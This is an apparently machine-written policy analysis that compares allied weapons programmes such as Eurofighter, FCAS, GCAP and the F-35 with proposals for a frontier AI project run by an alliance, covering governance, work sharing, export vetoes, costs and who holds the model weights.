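# Allied Joint Defence Programmes as Models for an AI Project Run by an Alliance

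## What an AI project run by an alliance would have to do

Several governments and researchers have proposed that states build advanced artificial intelligence together. The members of such a project would pool money, computer chips and researchers in one institution, which would train frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model.

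The usual argument for pooling resources is cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million and would cost $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The computing cluster for a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run. Only the richest companies and states could pay such sums alone.

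The best-known plans are civilian and are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would develop AI "for civilian rather than military purposes". *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, estimated that a European version would need €30–35 billion over its first three years.

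On 2 December 2026 seven European states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts total initial funding at over €1 billion.

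A civilian project leaves a gap, because the governments that join it still have armed forces and a military motive, the wish to develop AI quickly in order to gain, or not to lose, military advantage. Germany, France, Italy and Poland all belong to EFAI. In November 2026 the same four, with Sweden, were planning an international centre for AI in defence, as Frank (2026) reported in *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung*. Germany had also agreed to develop military AI with Britain, according to Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI* (2026). EFAI had not started work, so these plans don't show that it failed, but the four governments do not seem to have expected a research laboratory to meet their defence needs.

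Brundage calls military uses "one of the hardest parts" of his plan and wonders whether the project should admit defensive military work after all. He also offers a partial answer, which is that as the joint project grew, any adversary's military AI would shrink as a share of the world's total, and members would need to spend less on their own military AI. That could work late in a very successful project, but in the early years the adversary's share would hardly have changed, and members would have the same reasons to arm as before.

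Some proposals therefore limit membership to allies and let the project serve their defence openly. Belfield's proposed partnership of the United States, its allies and leading AI companies is modelled most closely on a fighter aircraft programme. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a British–Canadian partnership to use AI in both countries' militaries and economies, rather than to build frontier models. Not every plan for an allied project has a defence mission. The research group Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would admit only close American allies and makers of chip technology as founding members, but it hopes the project would hold back the most dangerous military applications.

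### Why CERN and the space station are weak comparisons

The CERN comparison is sound on economics. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so European governments built them jointly, and Belfield accepts that AI computing clusters are going the same way. But he objects that CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor project ITER are mainly scientific, include states that are adversaries elsewhere, and are meant to make decisions on scientific grounds. Frontier AI is far more of a dual-use technology, with both civil and military applications.

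An AI project needs a level of secrecy that CERN can do without, and it has a reason to keep rivals out. CERN's members lose nothing when a physicist in Beijing reads about a new particle, but a spy who copies a model's weights obtains the capability itself.

Another, more important weakness is that these projects, however well they have worked, are not evidence of whether a government will give up national military work for a joint programme. CERN never had to replace a weapons programme, because no member needed a giant collider for its defence. The United States and Russia both kept their military space programmes while they ran the space station together, and nobody had expected the station to end them.

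Joint weapons programmes are a closer parallel, since their members had armed forces to equip and, often, arms industries to protect, but a trained AI model can be copied and an aircraft cannot. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. States could share the expensive work of training and then each run the finished model at home. No fighter programme can give every member the whole product in this way, so the aircraft cases may make sharing look harder than it would be for AI. They may also make it look safer, because a government can refuse to deliver the next aircraft but cannot recall a copied file.

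### The inner claim and the outer claim

Two claims about an alliance's AI project need separate tests. The inner claim is that members would stop or shrink their own military AI efforts once they had a joint one. The outer claim is that the rival bloc would race harder because of it. (A bloc here is a group of states tied by a defence alliance or a comparable security partnership.)

Forethought's draft treaty turns part of the inner claim into an obligation. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Even if every member complied, much national military AI would remain. A defence ministry could adapt an existing model for cyber operations or for picking targets and stay far below the threshold. A treaty might therefore get members to give up separate frontier training, but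 they look much less likely to give up separate military AI.

Chatham House (2026) finds that geopolitical tension, the growth of dual-use AI and worry about technological dependence are pushing more countries to develop their own AI capabilities. A joint project would have to reverse this trend among its members, not just prevent it.

On the outer claim, the proposals reach different conclusions but could both be right, because they compare an allied project with different alternatives. Forethought compares it with a project led by the United Nations, and lists as a drawback that an allied project is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". Belfield compares it with a project that Washington runs alone, and expects the allied project to alarm rivals less, partly because a leader planning a surprise attack would have to bring allies and companies into the secret.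 A claim that an allied project would make rivals race harder is therefore unclear unless it names the alternative.

Either claim can hold without the other. Members decide whether to drop national programmes based on the access, contracts and say in decisions they get from each other, while the rival's leaders decide whether to speed up based on what they can see from outside and what they conclude from it. Members might merge everything they have, and the rival might then face one large opponent instead of several small ones. They might merge very little while the rival reacts to the announcement anyway, leaving the bloc with duplicate programmes to pay for and a harder race. Or the project might satisfy its members and leave the rival's pace unchanged, because the rival was already moving as fast as its supply of chips allowed.

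The claims can also conflict. Brundage wants a single project far ahead of the rest because its staff could then slow down for safety when they needed to. He is concerned about race pressure, the incentive to move faster and take less care because a rival may get there first, which game theorists have also modelled formally. A long lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of the next) relieves that pressure inside the bloc, but a rival government would see the same lead as a threat. It may have more to fear if the members combine their efforts well.

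Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other side less safe, so the other side responds in kind. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet lead did not exist, but the United States built up its own force to be safe. Soviet leaders then faced a real American lead and built up theirs. Belfield names secrecy as a key cause of such panics. This is a problem for an AI project, which must keep its weights secret to prevent theft while persuading a rival that it isn't concealing anything more threatening.

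### What the military motive consists of

The inner claim is hard to judge because governments have at least four reasons for wanting military AI of their own, and a shared project could address some of them much better than others. Belfield makes a similar division when he writes that states outside a national AI project may fear for their "security, sovereignty, prosperity and prestige".

Fear of the rival bloc is the simplest motive. A defence ministry that expects an adversary to have better cyber weapons or faster targeting wants something to counter them, and it may not care much whose laboratory produced it. An allied project can meet this need in full if its models reach the armed forces in time, which a civilian charter rules out.

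Fear of dependence on an ally is harder to ease, and an allied project can make it worse. The OECD essay describes a "dependency dilemma" in which a foreign supplier can restrict or withdraw access to AI at any time, but a country that holds back from using AI may fall behind economically and militarily. According to the essay, American firms had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Washington summit that partners in NATO and in the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) cannot match American scale, as The Next Web reported in *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026).

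Whether the project reduces its members' dependence on the strongest member depends on who holds the weights. It does if each member has a working copy. If the strongest member keeps the weights at home and grants the others access, the others will have helped pay for a system they need its permission to use. To guard against an American takeover, Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. These measures would make it hard for the United States to seize the model, but they would not let a single ally use it if the others refused. A project that left the United States out would still be exposed to American pressure. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht complains that nobody who wants to build frontier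 AI without the Americans is working out how to protect the project from American coercion and a backlash at home at the same time.

Industrial and employment interests concern who gets the work. CFG's case for a European institution relies heavily on them. It quotes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which found that nobody in the EU had built a company worth over €100 billion from scratch in fifty years. A joint project can spread contracts among its members, but only so far, because a large cluster has to be built in a particular country. Belfield would put it in the United States, and Forethought would put half the data centres there. Spreading the machines more widely can slow training. In one experiment that Belfield cites, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

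Prestige is the least tangible of the four, and it does not always work against sharing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the American government wanted a victory in the space race when it set out in the early 1960s to create Intelsat, the international satellite communications organisation. Leading a joint venture also brought prestige. Emmanuel Macron spoke for Europeans in general when he said in December 2026 that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). A project's junior members get less prestige than its leader, and some may want a national model for the same reason that they want a national airline.

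A defence mission removes one objection to a joint project by answering the fear of the rival bloc. It does not by itself address concerns about dependence, jobs or standing, so a government that cares most about those could join the project, pay its share and still keep its national programme running.

### Five questions for every case

The allied programmes of the past differ in size, purpose and period, so a comparison needs the same questions for each.

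1. Who decides? Members may need unanimity, they may vote, or a lead nation may take the main decisions because it pays most and holds the key technology. Belfield thinks that unanimity risks gridlock and that any voting rule risks outvoting the United States, so he expects Washington to decide and the allies to have a right to complain and to leave.

2. Who may use and modify the result? The issue is operational sovereignty, a state's ability to use, maintain and modify a system without another state's permission. It includes sales abroad, where one member may hold an export veto over a system that all of them built. For AI the practical difference lies between holding the weights and sending queries to a computer in another country.

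3. What did it cost in money and time? Delay deserves more attention here than in most studies of arms procurement. A fighter that arrives ten years late may still serve for thirty. A frontier model that arrives two years late is no longer a frontier model, and members who foresee the delay have a good reason to keep something of their own going.

4. Did national programmes end? A government can cancel a national programme, shrink it, continue it under another name or start a new one later. It also matters whether the joint programme was the reason. A state that had no money for a fighter of its own gave up nothing by joining a shared one.

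5. How did rivals react? This is the hardest to establish. Rivals arm for many reasons at once, and a build-up that follows a joint programme may owe nothing to it. Evidence that the rival's leaders discussed the programme, or ordered a weapon specifically to counter it, should count for much more than the order of events.

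## Eurofighter and the split over its successors

The Eurofighter Typhoon is a twin-engine fighter that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain have developed and built together since the mid-1980s. The programme has no lead nation. The four governments make the main decisions by consensus and divide the industrial work according to how many aircraft each buys. France took part in the early negotiations and then left to build its own fighter, the Rafale, so the case shows why governments stay in a joint programme and why they leave.

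### Why France left

In the early 1980s European air forces expected to face a new generation of Soviet fighters within about a decade, and Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had no aircraft that could match them. Michael Heseltine, who became British defence secretary in January 1983, wanted a European solution. *Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1* (Ritchie, 2025), a history from the RAF's Air Historical Branch, reports that he argued the partners could start with as many as 800 to 1,000 orders between them, and that a national development would cost 15–20% more than a shared one. RAF staff learned that they were unlikely to get a new fighter unless several countries built it together.

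A previous attempt with France had collapsed two years earlier, partly because the partners disagreed over who would lead and whose engine to use. The same disagreements soon returned, at first as an argument about the aircraft's weight. France wanted about 8.5 tonnes and British military advisers wanted about 10.5. In July 1984 five defence ministers settled on 9.5 tonnes. The negotiators then spent a year arguing over a quarter of a tonne.

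The dispute over weight mattered because ministers were using weight as a rough measure of how sophisticated and expensive the aircraft would be. Weight also affected whose engine the aircraft would carry. A light fighter suited the new engine that the French company SNECMA was planning, while a heavier one needed more thrust and favoured a design from Rolls-Royce and its partners. France also wanted an aircraft that could fly from its carriers, which limited the weight further. The other four countries replied that the French navy had never signed the agreed requirement.

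The French manufacturer Dassault already had a demonstrator aircraft, the ACX, under way. According to Ritchie, Dassault refused to discuss technical details with the other companies and argued that it should lead the project. In June 1985 France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. Britain also wanted to lead parts of the project. A Cabinet committee had told British negotiators to seek the lead on the engine for Rolls-Royce and to keep France from leading on the airframe, and British arms-sales officials hoped the new fighter would win back export markets from Dassault. Ritchie works largely from British records, so he mostly describes French motives as British officials understood them.

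France split from Britain, Germany and Italy at a meeting in Turin that ran into the early hours of 2 August 1985. The other three signed an agreement to go ahead, and Spain joined them in September. France developed the ACX into the Rafale. It tried unsuccessfully to recruit Spain to that programme in 1987 and 1988, and built the aircraft alone.

France could leave because it could build its own fighter. Dassault had sold about 1,500 of its Mirage fighters abroad and was already working on its next aircraft, and Ritchie judges that only France could realistically consider a national alternative. Some British officials preferred an all-British fighter to further concessions, but the cost would probably have ruled it out. Without Eurofighter, most of its members would probably have bought American aircraft, and France, the only government with a serious programme of its own, kept it. It therefore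 seems wrong to credit Eurofighter with ending four national programmes. In an allied AI project, a member that already had a company building frontier models would be in France's position.

Delay also made agreement harder. Britain's chief of defence procurement warned in May 1983 that "if we waited too long, we would all be locked into national solutions". Dassault kept working on the ACX during the negotiations, so a compromise became less attractive to France the longer they lasted.

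### Who decides and who gets the work

The programme has two central bodies, one for the governments and one for industry. The governments work through NETMA, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency. According to *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, NETMA coordinates the project and manages the contracts with industry, but all four governments have to agree to any upgrade of the aircraft. They are supposed to answer within 40 working days but often struggle to.

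The main aircraft company in each country belongs to a consortium, Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, and a second consortium makes the engines. Each partner has its own final assembly line. The four governments place orders through NETMA with the aircraft consortium, which sends the work back to companies in the same four countries.

Consensus is harder to reach when members use the aircraft differently. In 2008–09 RAF Typhoons flew 10,000 hours, while each of the other three air forces flew fewer than 4,000. Britain also needed the aircraft to be able to attack ground targets earlier than its partners did. It could fly its Typhoons wherever it liked and hire British companies to maintain them, but it relied on joint contracts for spare parts. When those parts came late, the RAF took them from other Typhoons. Members therefore have considerable control over how they use their aircraft from day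 to day, but much less over how the aircraft are modified.

Each Eurofighter partner's share of the production work depended on how many aircraft it ordered. The partners originally planned to buy 765 aircraft, with Britain and Germany each doing about a third of the work. After the Cold War, Germany's defence minister, Volker Rühe, cut the planned German order from 250 aircraft to 140 to save money, as Jeziorski reported in a trade magazine. The German manufacturer DASA had 33% of the development work, but according to Flight International, an order for 140 aircraft entitled it to only 23% of production. DASA had to give up making the tail fin, and one German executive called the quarrel "a very stupid struggle".

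| | Britain | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planned orders | 250 | 250 | 165 | 100 |
| Original work share | 33% | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Orders after all four made cuts | 232 | 140 | 121 | 87 |
| Work share those orders implied | 40% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| Orders after the 1996 settlement | 232 | 180 | 121 | 87 |
| Revised work share | 37.42% | 29.03% | 19.52% | 14.03% |

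Germany solved the problem in January 1996 by promising to buy more aircraft, 180 in total, which was about the number Jeziorski had reported it would need to keep a 30% share. The British procurement minister, James Arbuthnot, told Parliament that this had "largely resolved" the matter and that British industry would receive some £9 billion of work, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of debates. The final percentages in Hansard (1998) match the revised orders exactly.

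As its designers intended, the rule prevented governments from keeping the jobs while cancelling the purchases. But it also led Germany to commit to 40 more fighters to protect its factories. Germany did not keep that commitment, and over the first three production batches it bought 143 aircraft, close to Rühe's original figure. The other partners had cut their orders too, so those 143 still made up 30% of the total.

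An AI project could not copy this formula, because members would not each order a set number of models. It would have to tie work to something else, such as each member's payments or the computing power it supplies. Whatever the measure, members would have a reason to inflate their figures when contracts were at stake and cut them afterwards.

### What sharing cost in money and time

Britain's auditors give the fullest figures. The British share of development cost rose from the £3.2 billion that ministers approved in 1987 to £6.7 billion. Production stayed within its £13.5 billion budget, but only because Britain bought 160 aircraft instead of 232. Each aircraft cost 75% more than planned, counting both development and production. The RAF received its first Typhoon in June 2003, 54 months late.

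The National Audit Office attributed 22 months of the 54-month delay to problems with the joint arrangements and the other 32 to the complexity of the technology, which rigid work-share rules made harder to manage. It attributed £2.2 billion of a £3.5 billion cost overrun to a mixture of inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and difficult technology, and said that nobody could separate these causes precisely.

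Defence economists' rule of thumb for such penalties is that the total cost of developing a system grows with the square root of the number of partners, and the development time with the cube root. If one country alone would spend *C* and take *T* years, *n* partners together spend *C* × √*n* and take *T* × ∛*n* years. Partners who split the bill equally each pay *C* / √*n*.

| Partners | Total development cost | Each partner's equal share | Development time |
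|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.08 |

With four partners, then, development costs twice as much in total, each member pays half of what it would have spent alone, and the work takes about 1.6 times as long. Each additional partner lowers what every member pays but makes the project take longer.

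The evidence for these exact exponents is thin. Nobody has built the same fighter both alone and with partners, so any estimate has to compare aircraft that also differ in ambition and budget. Eurofighter's record fits the rule only loosely. Measured from the approval of full development in November 1987, the first British delivery took 1.4 times as long as planned. If the 22 months that the auditors blamed on the joint arrangements were the only delay, the figure would be about 1.2. Both figures probably understate the delay from collaboration, because the 1987 timetable was already for a four-country programme.

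Two upgrades to the Typhoon offer a closer comparison. In June 2004 Britain asked industry to add a ground-attack capability to its earliest Typhoons, for Britain alone, and the RAF declared the aircraft ready 49 months later. In April 2005 the four partners requested a ground-attack upgrade for the next batch, and in 2011 the auditors expected delivery to begin 86 months after that request. The joint upgrade was therefore expected to take 1.8 times as long, slightly more than the rule predicts. It also included extra weapons and new cockpit controls, so not all the difference came from having partners.

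France had no partners to consult on the Rafale, but the programme still ran years behind schedule. France had planned to bring the aircraft into service in 1996, but the French navy did not receive its first deliveries until the end of 2000. Budget cuts after the Cold War slowed both the Rafale and the Eurofighter.

The rule can also make the savings look larger than they are, because development is only part of the cost and members seldom pay equal shares. Britain paid for about a third of Eurofighter's development, so by the rule it would have paid two-thirds of what a national effort cost, rather than half. Britain spent £6.7 billion on development, which implies that it would have spent about £10 billion developing the aircraft by itself. With production unchanged at £13.5 billion, the national fighter would have cost around £23.5 billion instead of £20.2 billion, or 17% more, which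 is within Heseltine's prediction of 15–20%. This estimate is rough and ignores any savings from a longer production run, but it suggests that sharing saved Britain a useful but modest amount.

Ritchie concludes that collaboration brought significant penalties in time and cost, and that their size is hard to establish. The same seems true of the penalties the rule predicts. It is reasonable to expect a joint project to take longer and cost more in total than a national one, but the square root is too uncertain to base a budget on. If the time penalty did carry over to AI, it would matter more than the money, because frontier models become outdated so quickly. Four partners would then need about 29 months to build a model that one of them could build in 18.

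### The export veto

Every Typhoon contains parts from all four countries, and each government licenses its own companies' arms exports. Any of the four can therefore block a sale that another has negotiated by refusing to license its parts. This veto matters most to Britain, which has led the largest export campaigns.

Saudi Arabia agreed to buy 72 Typhoons in 2007 and signed a preliminary agreement with Britain for another 48 in March 2018. Germany, already uneasy about the Saudi-led war in Yemen, stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. This blocked the sale of the 48 extra aircraft. In early 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, complained to the German government that the ban was damaging British and European defence companies. In January 2024 Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said that it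 would no longer oppose the sale, citing Saudi Arabia's role in shooting down missiles that the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired at Israel.

Turkey's request for 40 Typhoons followed a similar course over a shorter period. Britain, Italy and Spain were willing to supply them, but Germany hesitated before approving the sale in July 2025. That October Turkey signed a contract with Britain for 20 aircraft, worth up to £8 billion.

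In both cases Germany blocked the sale for political reasons until its policy changed. The member that wanted the sale could do little except lobby. Some people will see this as a flaw in the programme, but a German voter who objected to the Yemen war might reasonably think the programme worked as it should, since Germany had not agreed to arm whomever Britain chose.

The same veto would be much weaker in an AI project. Germany could block Typhoon sales because each new aircraft needed new German parts, whereas a member with its own copy of the weights would need nothing more from its partners. Their veto would rest only on that member's treaty promise, and they might not find out if it broke the promise. A veto could work if the project kept the weights in one place, but members would then again depend on whoever held them.

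### FCAS and the return of the leadership dispute

The Eurofighter partners split over a successor to the aircraft. Britain and Italy pursued a separate programme, while Germany and Spain joined France in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany had announced in 2017. Some of the partners had also bought the American-led F-35.

FCAS was to consist of a new fighter, drones to fly alongside it and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them with other aircraft. The fighter would replace the Rafale in France and the Eurofighter in Germany and Spain in 2040, according to SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025). Dassault was to lead on the fighter. Airbus represented Germany on that part of the project and also had a Spanish arm, so Dassault feared that Airbus would hold two of the three national shares.

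Defense.info's *The FCAS Saga* describes the central question as who would lead the fighter. Dassault, which had designed fighters on its own for decades, insisted on clear leadership and wanted to choose suppliers for their ability rather than divide each package of work by nationality. Airbus refused to become a subcontractor on an aircraft that German and Spanish taxpayers were helping to fund. A single designer probably produces a better aircraft faster, as the delays to Eurofighter suggest, but the other governments then have to pay for skills that their countries will not acquire.

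Disagreement over intellectual property made the problem worse. Germany wanted enough access to the design to maintain and modify the aircraft itself. Dassault was prepared to share knowledge that the programme created, but not what it had learned from earlier aircraft. In 2021 its chief executive, Éric Trappier, asked what would protect the company if it handed over such knowledge and the partners then cancelled the programme. His worry turned out to be well founded. Any AI company that governments asked to bring its training methods into a joint laboratory would face the same risk, since it could not take them back if the project failed.

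The governments also wanted different aircraft. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) explains that France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. Germany needed neither from this aircraft. The partners could have built two versions, but France rejected that option, which would have weakened its authority over the design and raised questions about sharing technology connected with its nuclear forces. The carrier requirement and Dassault's claim to lead had also helped break up the five-nation fighter programme in 1985.

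By November 2025 the partners were considering dropping the fighter and keeping only the combat cloud, and several deadlines for a decision passed. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that the two governments gave up on the joint aircraft on 8 June 2026. The French president's office said in a statement, quoted in SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud*, that Berlin had thought it impossible to put more pressure on the companies. Although the governments were the customers and were paying for the work, they could not make two companies share a design that neither would let the other control.

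Within two days Airbus was leading a new consortium to develop a fighter with German support, according to Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026). After nine years of joint planning, Germany was backing a separate aircraft. As of December 2026, FCAS has no joint fighter, and the main part that remains is the combat cloud, software that lets different national aircraft exchange data. This software has been easier to share than the aircraft, perhaps because no member has to give up its own fighter to use it.

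### GCAP and Canada's seat as an observer

Britain and Italy joined Japan in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which is due to deliver its first fighter in 2035. The three governments signed a treaty in December 2023 that created a joint agency, the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO). GIGO places contracts with Edgewing, a joint venture owned equally by BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company in which Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has a stake. Because Edgewing has authority over the design of the whole aircraft, the programme should need less bargaining between national companies than Eurofighter did.

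GCAP also has a clearer common purpose than FCAS had. None of its members asked for a carrier aircraft or a nuclear bomber, and all want to replace fighters at about the same time. Exports were an obstacle at first because Japan strictly limited weapons sales. Chavez (2026), in *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane*, reported that Japan had already loosened these limits for GCAP and that in March 2026 the ruling party was working on a wider reform that might allow sales even to countries at war.

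Money has caused more trouble. Chavez cited reports that costs had tripled, although the aircraft was still in early design. Edgewing was due to receive its first design contract by the end of 2025, but Britain had not yet published the defence investment plan that would fund its share. The partners kept the work going with a £686 million stop-gap contract, which ran out on 30 June 2026. Britain published the plan that day, promising £8.6 billion over four years, more than the roughly £6 billion the partners had expected.

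Three days later the governments awarded Edgewing a £4.6 billion contract for 18 months of work (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet*). Japan had been so impatient that its prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain. Shigeki Muto, a retired Japanese air defence commander, was calmer in March. He called the delay a "funding adjustment phase rather than a structural crisis" and expected it to set the prototype back by a few months to a year.

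Muto's judgement looks sound so far, since the money did arrive. But the treaty left GIGO dependent on three national budgets, so a British dispute over public spending held up engineers in Italy and Japan for half a year. To avoid a similar funding gap, the members of an AI project could pay in advance or give the joint body its own reserves.

Canada joined GCAP in July 2026 as its first observer. *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project* (Dominguez, 2026) reported that Canada wanted to widen its ties during tensions with Washington. *Canada pays no entry fee as observer in next-generation jet fighter program* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the status gives Ottawa a close view of the programme at no cost. It does not make Canada a fourth partner or commit it to buying the aircraft, so it is a cheap way for Canada to keep an alternative open.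 The existing members gain a possible customer without renegotiating their shares of the work, although they would have to do so if Canada later asked to join fully.

In October 2026 Edgewing opened the first of its three engineering sites, in Turin, and planned to open the British and Japanese sites in the following months (West 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). As of December 2026, the programme is five months into its 18-month contract and the aircraft is still in design. Current funding runs out around the end of 2027, when all three governments will have to agree on the next contract.

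## The F-35 partnership led by the United States

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: one for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically and one for large aircraft carriers. The United States began the programme in the 1990s as the Joint Strike Fighter, and eight allies joined it as partners. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 1,310 aircraft by March 2026, according to its *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026).

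The United States leads the F-35 programme, whereas Eurofighter's members decide by consensus. Nobody disputed American leadership, so the programme avoided the kind of quarrel that drove France out of Eurofighter and later contributed to the collapse of FCAS. In exchange, the partners depend on the United States for as long as they fly the aircraft. Belfield models his proposed AI partnership on the F-35, and the allies who joined it would face a similar trade-off.

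### What each level of partner bought

Allies could join the development phase at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. The figures below come from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| Partner | Level | Cash for development | Posts in the programme office | Aircraft it expected to buy |
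|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | $2,056 million | 10 | 150 |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 5 | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 3 | 85 |
| Turkey | III | $175 million | 1 | 100 |
| Australia | III | $144 million | 1 | 100 |
| Norway | III | $122 million | 1 | 48 |
| Denmark | III | $110 million | 1 | 48 |
| Canada | III | $100 million | 1 | 60 |

Britain helped write the aircraft's requirements and choose the manufacturer. The Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. Britain could use the technical data it received to design, make or support any version of the aircraft, whereas a Level III partner could use its data only for work on the development project. All the partners would get their aircraft ahead of later foreign customers, and might earn a levy on sales to those customers.

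The Pentagon had wanted about $2.5 billion from Britain, or roughly 10% of the expected cost. It accepted less, and obtained concessions from Britain on sales to third countries. In the F-35 programme, unlike in Eurofighter, the lead nation could bargain for rights over exports at the start.

The partners' contributions did not rise when costs did. In 2003 the partners were paying 13.7% of the development bill. By 2006 the bill had grown by more than $8 billion, the United States had absorbed the whole increase, and the partners' share had fallen to 10.9%, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006). At that point the partners had paid about $6 million in development money for each aircraft they expected to buy, and the United States about $15 million. Getting a stealth fighter on such favourable terms helps to explain why governments with aircraft industries of their own accepted so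 little control.

A Joint Program Office led by an American officer runs the F-35 program from day to day. Each partner has a national deputy there, and the office employs more than 2,200 people worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). The three levels of partnership applied only to development. For production, all the partners signed a single agreement under which each pays a share of common costs proportional to the number of aircraft it plans to buy.

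### Competition in place of guaranteed work

The F-35 programme adopted a rule it called "best value", under which companies in partner countries had to compete for contracts, whereas Eurofighter tied factory work to orders. American officials expected this to be cheaper, because guaranteed work shares had pushed up costs in earlier joint programmes, as GAO reported.

The partners accepted the rule but still wanted work for their companies. Several told GAO's auditors that they could keep political support at home only if their companies won contracts worth about as much as the government had paid in. Lockheed therefore signed side agreements with some governments and suppliers that listed the contracts they could bid for and what those might be worth. It promised at least one foreign company a set amount of work. Pentagon officials said they did not know exactly what these agreements contained.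 They admitted that the agreements departed from the competitive approach and hoped there would be few more.

American export controls also hindered competition. Foreign companies often needed technical information before they could bid, and American companies could not send it without a licence. The programme had used more than 400 export authorisations before full development began, and officials expected to need over 1,000 more. One partner complained that its companies had missed chances to bid because the paperwork took too long.

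Even so, the system spread a lot of work across countries. BAE Systems makes the tail in Britain, and Italy has a final assembly line at Cameri that also delivers aircraft for the Netherlands. Japan has one at Nagoya although it was never a partner, so a country could get a factory without paying for development.

An AI project could use "best value" more easily than Eurofighter's formula, which depends on a count of aircraft. The smaller members might not like the result, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and would probably win most of the large contracts. The other governments would then ask for side agreements of their own.

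### Development, acquisition and lifetime cost

Published prices for the F-35 run from tens of billions of dollars to two trillion, because they measure different things.

The official estimate of the F-35's development cost, which covers design and testing, rose from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion in 2003 and $41.5 billion in 2006. Acquisition cost also includes buying every aircraft the United States plans to order. GAO put this at $200 billion for about 2,600 aircraft in 2003. The planned fleet has since shrunk slightly, but the Pentagon's latest figure is $536.3 billion, including inflation, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026).

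Lifetime cost also includes fuel, crews, repairs and upgrades until the 2080s. In 2025 GAO reported a total of more than $2 trillion. The Pentagon has since lowered its estimate to $1.93 trillion, perhaps partly because it now expects to retire the Air Force's version in 2083 instead of 2088. Nearly three-quarters of the new estimate is for operating and supporting the aircraft.

These are American costs, and each partner buys and runs its own fleet. But a partner's spending probably follows a similar pattern, so the entry fee was a small part of its total cost. Turkey's $175 million fee would have bought fewer than three jets of the cheapest version at the Pentagon's 2023 estimate. The terms for getting parts, software and repairs over the next fifty years mattered much more than the fee, and the partners joined before anyone had settled them.

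### What a partner needs after delivery

An F-35 on a Norwegian airfield belongs to Norway, and no American has to approve its next flight. Keeping it useful is another matter.

The aircraft relies on software to fly, combine sensor readings and guide its weapons. A country with the source code, which programmers can read and change, could add its own missiles or check for hidden functions. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the code, not even Britain. Partners would instead request changes, which the United States would make and send out in new versions. Washington had some reason to be careful, because hackers had already stolen data from the programme.

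The F-35 also carries mission data files, which describe the radars, missiles and aircraft it is likely to meet in a particular region. An F-35 with old files can still fly, but it may fail to recognise a new radar or may label it wrongly. Partners do much of the work of preparing these files. Britain and Australia share one laboratory for it and Norway and Italy share another, but both laboratories are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and rely on American tools. An ally that adapted a shared AI model to its own needs inside an American data centre would depend on the United States in much the same way.

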